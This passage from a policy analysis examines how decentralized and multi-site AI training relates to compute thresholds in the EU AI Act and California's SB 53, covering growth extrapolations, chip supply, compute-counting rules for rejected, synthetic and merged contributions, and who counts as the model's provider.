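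Legal thresholds don't move with the frontier, so a network could cross them much sooner. What follows is an extrapolation, not a forecast. It starts from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP in March 2026:

years to reach a threshold = ln(threshold ÷ 4.8 × 10^23) ÷ ln(growth per year)

| Growth per year | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 1.0 years (March 2027) | 1.8 years (end of 2027) |
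| 5-fold | 1.9 years (early 2028) | 3.3 years (mid-2029) |

The second row reflects slower recent growth. Between the end of INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 and the release of Covenant-72B, the largest completed run grew eightfold in 1.3 years, or about fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but the 20-fold annual rate is high in large part because the earliest runs were so small. Growth of 600,000-fold implies that the runs of 2020 used between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, which one high-end chip can now perform within an hour.

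No decentralized run in 2026 has kept up with the faster rate, which implies a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by December. No run since Covenant-72B is known to have matched even its total. The next model planned on Bittensor's subnet 3 has about 110 billion parameters but uses only about 7.3 billion for each token, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model's description from when its weights were still random. Training it with 10^25 FLOP would take about 230 trillion tokens, 200 times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on. A single large run could still restore the trend, but no current project is close to one.

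### Where the chips could come from

Covenant-72B's published figures allow a rough estimate of how many chips a larger run would need. Its rounds add up to about 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, with an average of 17 peers running eight B200 chips each:

4.8 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (135 chips × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 4.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip

A conventional run from the same year provides a check. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a large model in August 2026 on computing time donated by a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives the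 planned total as 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months on 11 Nvidia racks of 72 chips each. That comes to about 4.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, almost the same rate as Covenant-72B's on chips of the same generation.

The comparison makes the network look better than it was, because it leaves out the time lost between rounds and the peers whose work never reached the model. Even so, Covenant-72B's total compute was small mostly because it had few chips. One donation gave Marin about six times as many chips and five times the compute.

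At Covenant-72B's speed, and at the $50 an hour that Cruz estimates for renting an eight-chip server, a 100-day run would need the following:

| Training compute | Chips | Rent | Share of AI chips outside the five largest owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,500 | $38 million | 0.14% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 25,000 | $380 million | 1.4% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 250,000 | $3.8 billion | 14% |

The last column uses two Epoch AI figures for late 2025. The world's AI chips had the computing power of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of that computing power. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

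The best-known decentralized training startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, nearly four times the rent in the first row, so lack of money alone would not prevent a run of 10^25 FLOP. The run in the second row would cost more than twice what they had raised.

These estimates scale costs in proportion to compute, which is optimistic. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need more than 300 servers like Covenant-72B's. If each server held its own replica, having that many replicas would make the model noticeably worse than one trained in a data center with the same FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates training on many small nodes and finds that hardware costs rise much faster than compute between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, largely for this reason.

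Epoch AI approaches the supply of chips through three comparisons:

| Comparison | Its size | Training run of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Idle AI chips | An unknown share of 15.7 million H100-equivalents | No estimate |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin's mining hardware | About $30 billion | About 3 × 10^27 FLOP |

There is a lot of computing power outside the leading AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15 percent. The remaining chips are not necessarily idle, and most belong to cloud companies that rent them out.

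The Folding@home estimate multiplies the network's peak speed by 100 days, as if every machine worked at full speed on training. Epoch AI assumes data centers reach about 30 percent of their chips' rated speed, and at that rate the total falls to about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues also warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into AI training, because the two kinds of work are so different.

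A network 130 times as large as Pluralis-8B's could reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. With the same mix of machines, it would have nearly 8,000 contributors at a time instead of 60, and Pluralis would have to expand its own machines by the same factor. That many volunteers is conceivable, since Folding@home had far more machines at its peak, but requests to join Pluralis-8B came from only 612 internet addresses.

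Bitcoin's machines are built for one calculation and can't train a model, but people have spent $30 billion on them because the network pays its contributors. The same sum would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt. Bittensor similarly pays contributors in its own token. Those payments attracted about 135 chips at a time for Covenant-72B, and a run at Bitcoin's $30 billion ceiling would need several hundred thousand.

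Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would allow runs with 50 to 5,000 times the compute if they also lasted longer. It adds that the current growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, runs would reach those ceilings in only 1.3 to 2.8 years if the ceilings stayed fixed. Three to six years is right only if the ceilings rise fivefold a year, in step with the frontier. Cheaper chips would raise them somewhat, but there is no obvious reason for the number of volunteers or the value of Bitcoin's hardware to rise with AI companies' spending.

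The projected catch-up date for decentralized training has the same problem. If the frontier grew fivefold a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would reach about 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP in five and a half years. That is about 1,000 times the Bitcoin ceiling, so the networks would run out of hardware long before they caught up.

The gap in computing speed may also be wider than Epoch AI reports. Epoch estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 1/300 the speed of the largest data centers. The published data on Covenant-72B's training rounds imply about 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, which would make the largest data centers nearly 5,000 times faster. Epoch's estimate probably reflects the chips' rated speed.

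### Multi-site training by large companies

A company that outgrows one data center can lay its own cables between several, which removes most of the difficulty that volunteers face. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an example network that would draw 10 gigawatts in total. Its data centers would sit beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would connect them. In 100 days, their combined 3.7 million or so GPUs could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

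The sites would use ordinary data-parallel training and synchronize at every step, so the model would lose nothing in quality. The question is whether they could do so fast enough:

1. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them in use for each token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of text.
2. The largest efficient batch would be about 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each update can take 4.8 seconds.
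3. To lose no more than 5 percent of the time, each synchronization must take under a quarter of a second.
4. Light in fiber needs 24 milliseconds for 4,800 kilometers. Sending the gradient takes about another 190 milliseconds on a connection of 6 petabits per second, for a total of about 220.

Six petabits per second is 100 million times a household's upload speed and 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But laying the fiber would cost only about $290 million and the switches another $120 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips.

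Companies already do this on a smaller scale. Lockwood's *multicluster training* collects public statements about it. Google trained the first Gemini model across several sites, placing one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips and using data parallelism between the groups. Microsoft has said that its network between data centers carries up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's example needs. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

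Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer large single sites. Every long link can fail, software for several sites is more complicated, and building in many places means dealing with many permitting authorities. A single cluster can also run any training method, while a group of distant sites would be at a disadvantage if a better method needed more communication. The main reason to spread out is to get enough electricity. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities are wary of building for one huge customer that might fail. Epoch AI therefore expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and groups of sites for projects beyond 10 gigawatts.

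Developments in 2026 fit this expectation. The largest known data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has grown from the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s in late 2025 to about 700,000, with 1.1 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. OpenAI is still investing in faster links inside its clusters, and in May it released a protocol for large training networks that it developed with five hardware and cloud companies (OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*, 2026).

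Low-communication methods are unlikely to give volunteers an advantage over these companies, since DiLoCo came from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI suggests that Google and Meta study such methods partly to reuse older chips and to keep training through hardware failures. Kryś and colleagues note that fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of an advanced chip, which also favors wealthy buyers. Even Prime Intellect trained its later and larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

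### Do decentralized runs defeat compute thresholds?

AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that decentralized training helps to undermine compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He already considered thresholds weak because compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers small companies and governments have to raise it. Better algorithms also let smaller models catch up. By his account, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months.

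Decentralized training could let a developer divide a run among facilities that each look unremarkable. Rules that make data centers identify their large customers usually set a compute threshold, and a developer could stay below it at every site. Ball doesn't expect the leading companies to do this, but worries that others might. He expects the technique to improve because nearly everyone in the field would gain from it, including Chinese developers who cannot freely buy American chips.

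Ball cautioned that nobody yet knew whether training would work across data centers with different owners or on mixed types of chip, or how many sites it could span. INTELLECT-1 and Google's tests with mixed chips have since shown that training across different owners, multiple sites and mixed chips is possible on a small scale.

The European and American thresholds apply to a model's total training compute, which is the same whether the run is at one site or split among 300. A developer who split a run to escape the law would also have to conceal the total or leave nobody clearly responsible for it. The public runs have not tested either possibility at these thresholds, because even the largest used far less compute.

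Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, consider the fears about decentralized training overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they said that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across many locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know who rents large amounts of compute. Their argument holds at the frontier, where a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 250,000 B200 chips for 100 days, which no loose network could quietly assemble.

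Their argument is much weaker at 10^25 FLOP, because frontier runs have grown while the legal threshold has stayed the same. About 2,500 chips would be enough for a run of that size. One academic project received nearly a third of that number in a single gift, and many more than a dozen organizations could rent or pool the full number. The argument is stronger at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though still weaker than at the frontier. A run of that size would take about 25,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which a network could raise only with payments far larger than any so far.

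*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a stronger warning that, if distributed training continues to scale, regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade. It also cites a more radical critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all computing infrastructure. A decade is a reasonable estimate for when distributed runs will reach the fixed thresholds, since even the slower growth in the extrapolation reaches 10^26 FLOP by mid-2029. It looks too short for them to reach the frontier, because networks that grow only as fast as the frontier never get closer to it.

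Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that decentralized projects limit how small a model regulators can reach, as long as enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centers. At present this matters only for the lowest European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which Covenant-72B exceeded without a large data center. Its organizers published their methods and results, so a regulator could learn about the model without finding a data center, but projects that did not publish would be harder to reach.

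Reinforcement learning could let decentralized runs reach the higher thresholds sooner. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher at the time, told Transformer that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier pre-training, but that reinforcement learning is poorly understood. If contributors to a much larger run did 80 percent of the computation, as in INTELLECT-2, a coordinator with about 500 B200 chips could direct 10^25 FLOP of training in 100 days, provided that the total includes the FLOP used to generate attempts.

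## Adding up the compute of a run with many operators

Suppose a network performs 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning and outside machines do 80 percent of it. The model is at the EU's systemic-risk threshold if their work counts, but at only a fifth of that level otherwise. The threshold applies to the model's total compute, so somebody has to decide what counts and add it up from many operators' records, some of them missing.

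### Estimating from the model or from the chips

Besides the 6ND formula, a coordinator can use the hardware method:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the average share of their peak speed that the chips reach. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models. The European Commission's guidelines allow either method.

In a conventional run, the two estimates are usually similar. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found an average difference of a factor of 1.4. They suggest that the regulator use the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which would typically be within about 20 percent of both.

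A network can produce a wider gap without anyone cheating. By the 6ND formula, Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator working from the hardware would start from the 24.4 peers active in an average round, each with eight B200 chips, and from rounds that add up to about 7.8 million seconds. The chips' peak speed is around 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. With 30 percent utilization, Epoch AI's assumption for data centers, the estimate would be:

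24.4 × 8 × 7.8 million × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 2.4 times the other figure. Part of the difference comes from counting peers whose work never entered the model, since the network used an average of only 16.9 submissions per round. The rest comes from assuming a higher utilization than the chips behind those submissions reached, which was only about 18 percent of peak speed. The run also lasted about twice as long as its rounds combined, so a regulator who counted calendar time at the same assumed utilization would about double the estimate.

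Nodes that join, crash or sit idle complicate the compute count in any network. A machine that fails halfway through a round has used chip time, but the tokens it processed don't contribute to the model. A volunteer's graphics card may also be doing other work, and Erben and colleagues note that utilization readings cannot distinguish between two programs running on one chip.

When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission suggests dividing the run into periods of constant hardware and adding up the compute from each. In Pluralis-8B, contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, so this method would require well over a thousand periods averaging 45 minutes each. Calculating the compute of each machine separately would be simpler, but it would require a usage log from all 330 machines.

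Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as regulators' main method because it is simple and reveals little about how a company trains its models. For a loose network, it makes more sense to rely mainly on calculating compute from the model's design, since the coordinator often publishes the design anyway.

The European Commission accepts any estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent, as long as the provider documents its assumptions, so neither method has to be exact. The 6ND estimate for Pluralis-8B would qualify, since it gives 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP and the company measured 3.1 × 10^22.

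### Stating the total before the run starts

The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before training begins. It considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run that builds the model's general abilities. Smaller experiments before that run are not included. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after release. A model can therefore start below 10^25 FLOP and exceed that threshold through years of further training.

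The procedure has two branches:

- If the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most, even though training may not have started. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the provider arrived at it.
- If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep watching its actual and expected compute. The two weeks then run from the moment it learns that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

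The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce these duties.

With the 30 percent margin, a run estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but its true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. A coordinator with any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 would be wise to assume the run could reach the threshold.

All this rests on an assumption in the AI Act's preamble that training involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A company reserves its chips months ahead, but a permissionless network can't, because nobody knows in advance who will contribute. However, if the coordinator has fixed the model and the number of tokens, a shortage of contributors makes the run take longer but doesn't reduce its total compute.

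Lidin and colleagues report that the Covenant-72B team extended the training schedule because too few peers took part in the first half of the run. Around step 80,000, the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps, about a week of training, so that the run could still reach its planned number of tokens.

An advance estimate can also be far too high. Nous Research planned to use 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Consilience and stopped after using 6 percent of that. Had the plan been three times larger, the Commission would have received notice of a systemic-risk model that was never finished. Such a false alarm takes the regulator little effort to handle and is easier to correct than a missed model.

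A network with no planned number of tokens needs a different trigger for the duty to notify. For continuous training by companies, Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty begin when the provider commits to a training regime that it projects will cross the threshold within a set period. A network could apply the same test using its current speed. With a period of one year, the duty would begin at about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, five times the speed of Covenant-72B's network.

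### What the Commission and California include

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute and generally includes everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. It leaves out evaluations, experiments that only inform the developers, training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from, and training auxiliary models that score answers. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

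California's rule is much shorter. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. The text has no list of exclusions, no margin of error, no mention of synthetic data and no two-week notice, though a person who starts training with the intent to use that much compute already counts as a frontier developer.

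SB 53 adds the compute of later training to that of pre-training. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, gave fine-tuning its own threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied when someone fine-tuned a model the bill already covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither amount alone reaches a threshold in SB 1047, but under SB 53 they add up to 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model.

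Neither California's law nor the Commission's guidelines contain specific rules for work by independent operators. Two proposals help fill this gap. Erben and colleagues would count work that updates the final weights or produces training material tied to the model's current state. They would not require developers to track minor items in detail if those items together make up less than 20 percent of the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would instead count nearly everything a developer spends in developing the final system, because each exclusion gives developers a way to shrink the figure. Their main exceptions are openly available resources that the developer obtained for free and work done purely to reduce risks to society.

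### Rejected and duplicated contributions

The network left out an average of 7.5 submissions per round of Covenant-72B. If the peers who sent them did as much work as the others, including their compute would raise the total from 4.8 × 10^23 to about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would include this compute, but Erben and colleagues would not, since they compare discarded training branches to general research.

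The Commission's position on rejected updates is less clear. A rejected update contributes nothing to the weights, which suggests leaving its compute out. But when a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. A network that ranks its peers and uses the best submissions does something similar. The better reading is probably that rejected updates don't count, because most of them are just spare capacity that would have been as useful as the work the network accepted. The case is harder when the network rejects entries in order to find the best one, as in the Teutonic-I contest. The final model was the 191st champion among 2,163 entries. If every entry had used the same compute, the total would be 11 times larger with the losing entries than without them.

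Peers in Covenant-72B could receive overlapping text, and two peers who train on the same page have both done the work. The Commission counts tokens each time the model processes them. In one of its worked examples, 61 billion tokens processed 164 times count as 10 trillion. A peer that copies another's submission has not done the training. If a coordinator estimates tokens by counting peers, as Covenant AI did, one undetected copyist among 17 peers would inflate the total by about 6 percent.

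### Validators' recomputation

Validators test each submission by running the model on small samples of text before and after applying it. This needs only predictions, which take about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. If the test text came to 1 percent of what each peer had trained on, the two passes would add about 0.7 percent to the training compute. Repeating a tenth of all training work would add 10 percent.

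The Commission excludes purely diagnostic work such as evaluations. Validators' checks arguably aren't purely diagnostic, since their scores decide which updates enter the model. But the checks use too little compute for this to matter often, and Erben and colleagues' 20 percent rule would cover them. Excluding them also avoids giving a network near a threshold a reason to check less.

### Attempts generated for reinforcement learning

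The choice of counting rule can change the total several times over. In INTELLECT-2, generating attempts took 4.5 times as many FLOP as training on them, so a count of weight updates alone would include only about 18 percent of the combined compute.

Erben and colleagues' treatment of a similar case supports the wider count. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took only 10^11. They would count both, because the games came from the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training any other program. The same reasoning applies well to a language model's attempts during reinforcement learning, no matter whose machine generated them.

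The closest item on the Commission's list is synthetic data, which counts unless it is publicly accessible. If contributors to an open network posted all their attempts in public storage, the coordinator could argue that the compute used to generate them no longer counts. However, the general rule on counting compute that contributes to capabilities supports the opposite conclusion. The Commission could resolve this by adopting the test of whether the data depend on the model's current state. For now, coordinators would have to ask the Commission. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an enforcement approach that relies mainly on technical talks with companies, which gives coordinators an opportunity to ask.

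A coordinator can estimate this part from the uploads. Generating a 10,000-token attempt with INTELLECT-2's 32-billion-parameter model takes 2 × 32 billion × 10,000 = 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP. The coordinator cannot see attempts that contributors generate but never upload, although the Commission's rule on discarded samples would include them.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

Generating ordinary training text with another model raises the same issue on a larger scale. Suppose a network trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If a private model of the same size generated all that text, and the network kept one token in ten, generating it took 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the training compute. The Commission would count this compute, but Erben and colleagues would not, because anyone can reuse such text for other models and an auditor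 can rarely tell which model generated it. They concede that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

Whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model is a separate question. INTELLECT-1's developers used outputs from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to adapt their model for conversation, and Llama took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that compute counted, INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that used 6 × 10^22 FLOP of its own, would be at almost four times the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission excludes it. Casper and colleagues would normally include a teacher's training compute, since otherwise a developer could use a lot of compute to train one model and then pass its abilities to another with little. However, their exception for open resources would cover Llama.

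### Forks and merged models

A fork starts from the weights of an existing model, and a merge combines the weights of several. The Commission adds in the compute behind any weights that a provider merges or starts from. Suppose a network spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, and two groups then each train a copy with another 3 × 10^24. Each fork has a total of 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. If the network merges them, the total is:

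6 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The base model's compute counts only once, as Erben and colleagues recommend. Adding the two forks' totals would count it twice and give 1.8 × 10^25. Every synchronization in DiLoCo is also a merge, but 6ND already gives the correct total because D includes the tokens of all replicas.

Erben and colleagues make an exception when a developer assembles a mixture-of-experts model from separately trained models. They would count only the largest component's compute, reasoning that combining models adds less capability than training one model with the same total compute. Ten groups could then train one component each with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the assembled model would count as 9 × 10^24 instead of 9 × 10^25. They acknowledge this loophole but saw no evidence that anyone was using it. The design suits volunteer networks better than companies,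 because the groups would hardly need to communicate during training.

Casper and colleagues' rules also leave a gap for relays. If the current champion in a contest like Teutonic-I is an open resource, each entrant counts only the training it adds, so the total never accumulates. They propose an exception for resources that the same developer released within about six months, and would treat organizations with a formal agreement as a single developer. Neither provision covers strangers in an open contest. Under the Commission's rule on starting weights, the total does accumulate, but a newcomer who modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only after a significant change. The indicative test for such a change is a third of the original compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

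Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit an itemized report, with a separate figure and justification for each activity. This would reduce most of these disputes. A network could list accepted training, rejected submissions, validation and generated attempts on separate lines, and the regulator could apply its own rule to them.

### Dividing the total among operators

If 20 equal peers had trained Covenant-72B, each one's share would have been:

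4.8 × 10^23 ÷ 20 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The run used nearly five times the lowest European threshold of 10^23, while an equal split would put each peer at a quarter of that threshold. The real shares were unequal, but even a peer whose work entered every round would have contributed only about 3 × 10^22. One person would have had to run four such peers to pass 10^23 alone.

The difference grows with the number of operators. In a run of 10^25 FLOP with 1,000 equal operators, each contributes 10^22 FLOP, which is a thousandth of the systemic-risk threshold and a tenth of the lowest threshold. At Covenant-72B's speed, two or three B200 chips could do that much in 100 days.

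Dividing a training run among many operators doesn't lower its compute total under Article 51(2) of the AI Act or SB 53, because both refer to the computation used to train the model.

Splitting a run among operators matters more for rules based on what one customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could assist regulators, points out that no single job can use more compute than the customer's total usage on that cloud. This limit is helpful when one customer trains a whole model on one cloud, but in a shared run it applies only to the customer's own part, and the model's total can be a thousand times larger.

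Development cost is no better a guide. Casper and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for it, partly because purchases leave records that auditors can check, but the coordinator may have almost no costs to record when volunteers donate their chips.

### Nominal or effective compute

The totals so far are nominal, meaning that they count all operations, efficient or not. Effective compute, the single-cluster training that would give an equally good model, is lower for a network with many replicas. For a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with 300 replicas, it is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP if, as Epoch AI estimates, each eightfold increase in replicas reduces it by a factor of 1.5. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted gives about 3 × 10^24. A law based on nominal compute would treat this model as a systemic risk. If the law used effective compute instead, it would not apply until the network's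 nominal compute reached three or four times the threshold.

A reasonable argument for the effective count is that legislators chose compute as a stand-in for capability, and this network's model would be no more capable than one a company trained well below the threshold. Nominal counting therefore burdens a volunteer project more heavily than a company with an equally capable model.

But nobody can measure effective compute directly, because it refers to a comparison run that never took place. The estimate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Covenant-72B performed almost as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2023, so by that comparison its effective compute is higher than its nominal 4.8 × 10^23. Better data and methods had more than made up for the slow network. A regulator that counted less compute for networks because of their lost efficiency would have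 to explain why it did not also count more for every improvement since the law was written, which would raise the totals for companies and networks alike. Erben and colleagues say that measuring such improvements at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive.

Effective compute would also be a poor basis for advance notice, because a coordinator who wanted to stay below the threshold could choose the most pessimistic published estimate of replica losses. For 64 replicas of a small model, those losses reach a factor of nine. California's review criteria favor definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, and nominal compute meets both criteria better.

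Existing rules all use nominal counts of operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues would likewise count the operations a model actually performs.

The AI Act leaves room for effective compute as evidence. A provider above the threshold can argue, using benchmark results or forecasts, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the total exceeds the threshold. While the leading models are near 10^27 FLOP, a provider with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 would have a good case, whether the compute came from a network or a single data center. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

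## Who counts as the developer

A total of 10^25 FLOP creates duties only if the law can attach them to someone. A company that trains a model in its own data center writes the software, picks the data, runs the chips and releases the result, so it doesn't matter which of these makes it the developer. A network divides them among at least seven roles. Covenant-72B, the largest completed decentralized run, shows who can fill them:

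| Role | What it involves | In Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Software author | Writes the training method and the code | Covenant AI, building on published methods such as DiLoCo |
| Coordinator | Fixes the model, data and rules, and starts the run | Covenant AI |
| Contributors | Supply and operate the chips | At least 70 peer IDs |
| Validators | Score submissions and store the shared model | Participants on Bittensor's subnet 3 |
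| Token holders | Own the currency that pays contributors, and may influence the rules | Holders of TAO and of the subnet's own token |
| Publisher | Releases the weights under its name | Covenant AI |
| Host | Stores the files | Cloudflare during training, a model repository afterwards |

Covenant AI filled three of the seven roles, so this is a fairly easy case. European law places its duties mainly on the publisher, while California and New York place theirs on whoever trains the model or starts the training. When different people hold these roles, who counts as the developer can depend on which law applies.

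### The European provider

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider". Under Article 3(3), which the European Commission interprets in its guidelines, a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Uploading the weights to a public repository is enough, and the provider can be based anywhere in the world.

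Most of the roles in the table fail this test. Contributors and validators help to develop the model but normally don't release it under their own names. Creating a training method doesn't make someone the developer of every model later trained with it. If a developer uploads a model to another organization's repository, the Commission treats the developer, not the host, as the provider.

Another of the Commission's examples closely resembles a training network. A consortium has different individuals or organizations develop a model for it, then places the model on the market. The provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case.

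If the coordinator is the provider, a contributor resembles a subcontractor and owes nothing under these rules. If the consortium is the provider, any fine falls on a group to which the contributor may belong, and the Commission gives no rule for dividing the fine among its members. The consortium may not need to be incorporated, because the Act's definition of a provider covers natural persons, legal persons and any "other body".

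The phrase "commercial activity" could take some volunteer projects out of the law. Students who train a model for fun and post it online could argue that they never placed it on the market. A network that pays contributors in a tradable token would find that harder to argue. The Commission has shown some sympathy for non-commercial projects. It raised its proposed lower threshold to 10^23 FLOP after finding that its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The higher threshold helps small projects, but it does not exempt non-commercial models above it.

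Open-source models have a partial exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider who qualifies does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training text. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

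To qualify, the weights must be public, and the license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. A research-only license would fail, as would one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Paying contributors in tokens should not be a problem in itself, because users still get the model for free, but charging tokens for access would be. Pluralis's approach, in which no contributor holds the complete model, would also fail if the company kept the weights private and sold access through the network.

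A coordinator who supplies the text can easily write the training summary. In the Teutonic-I contest, each entrant trained the current best model on text it chose, and nearly 200 successive winners produced the final version. Nobody could write an adequate summary without information from all of them.

### Changing somebody else's model

Under the Commission's indicative test, a newcomer who modifies an existing model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the newcomer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original posed systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it did not. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it documents its changes and the text it used for training. But if the original posed systemic risk,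 the law presumes that the new version does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

INTELLECT-2, the reasoning model that Prime Intellect trained from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, falls well short of this threshold. If contributors had attempted all 285,000 problems 16 times each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, generating the attempts would have taken about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP and training on all of them another 8.8 × 10^21. The total of about 1.2 × 10^22 is roughly 35 percent of the smaller fallback figure. The real threshold is even higher, since any 32-billion-parameter model trained on more than about 520 billion tokens took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Prime Intellect is therefore not a provider under the indicative test, and neither is anyone who lent it chips.

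The rule works less well for a relay. Suppose an open model took 10^24 FLOP, and each newcomer adds 30 percent of the compute behind the version it starts from. After nine newcomers the total is:

1.3^9 × 10^24 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP

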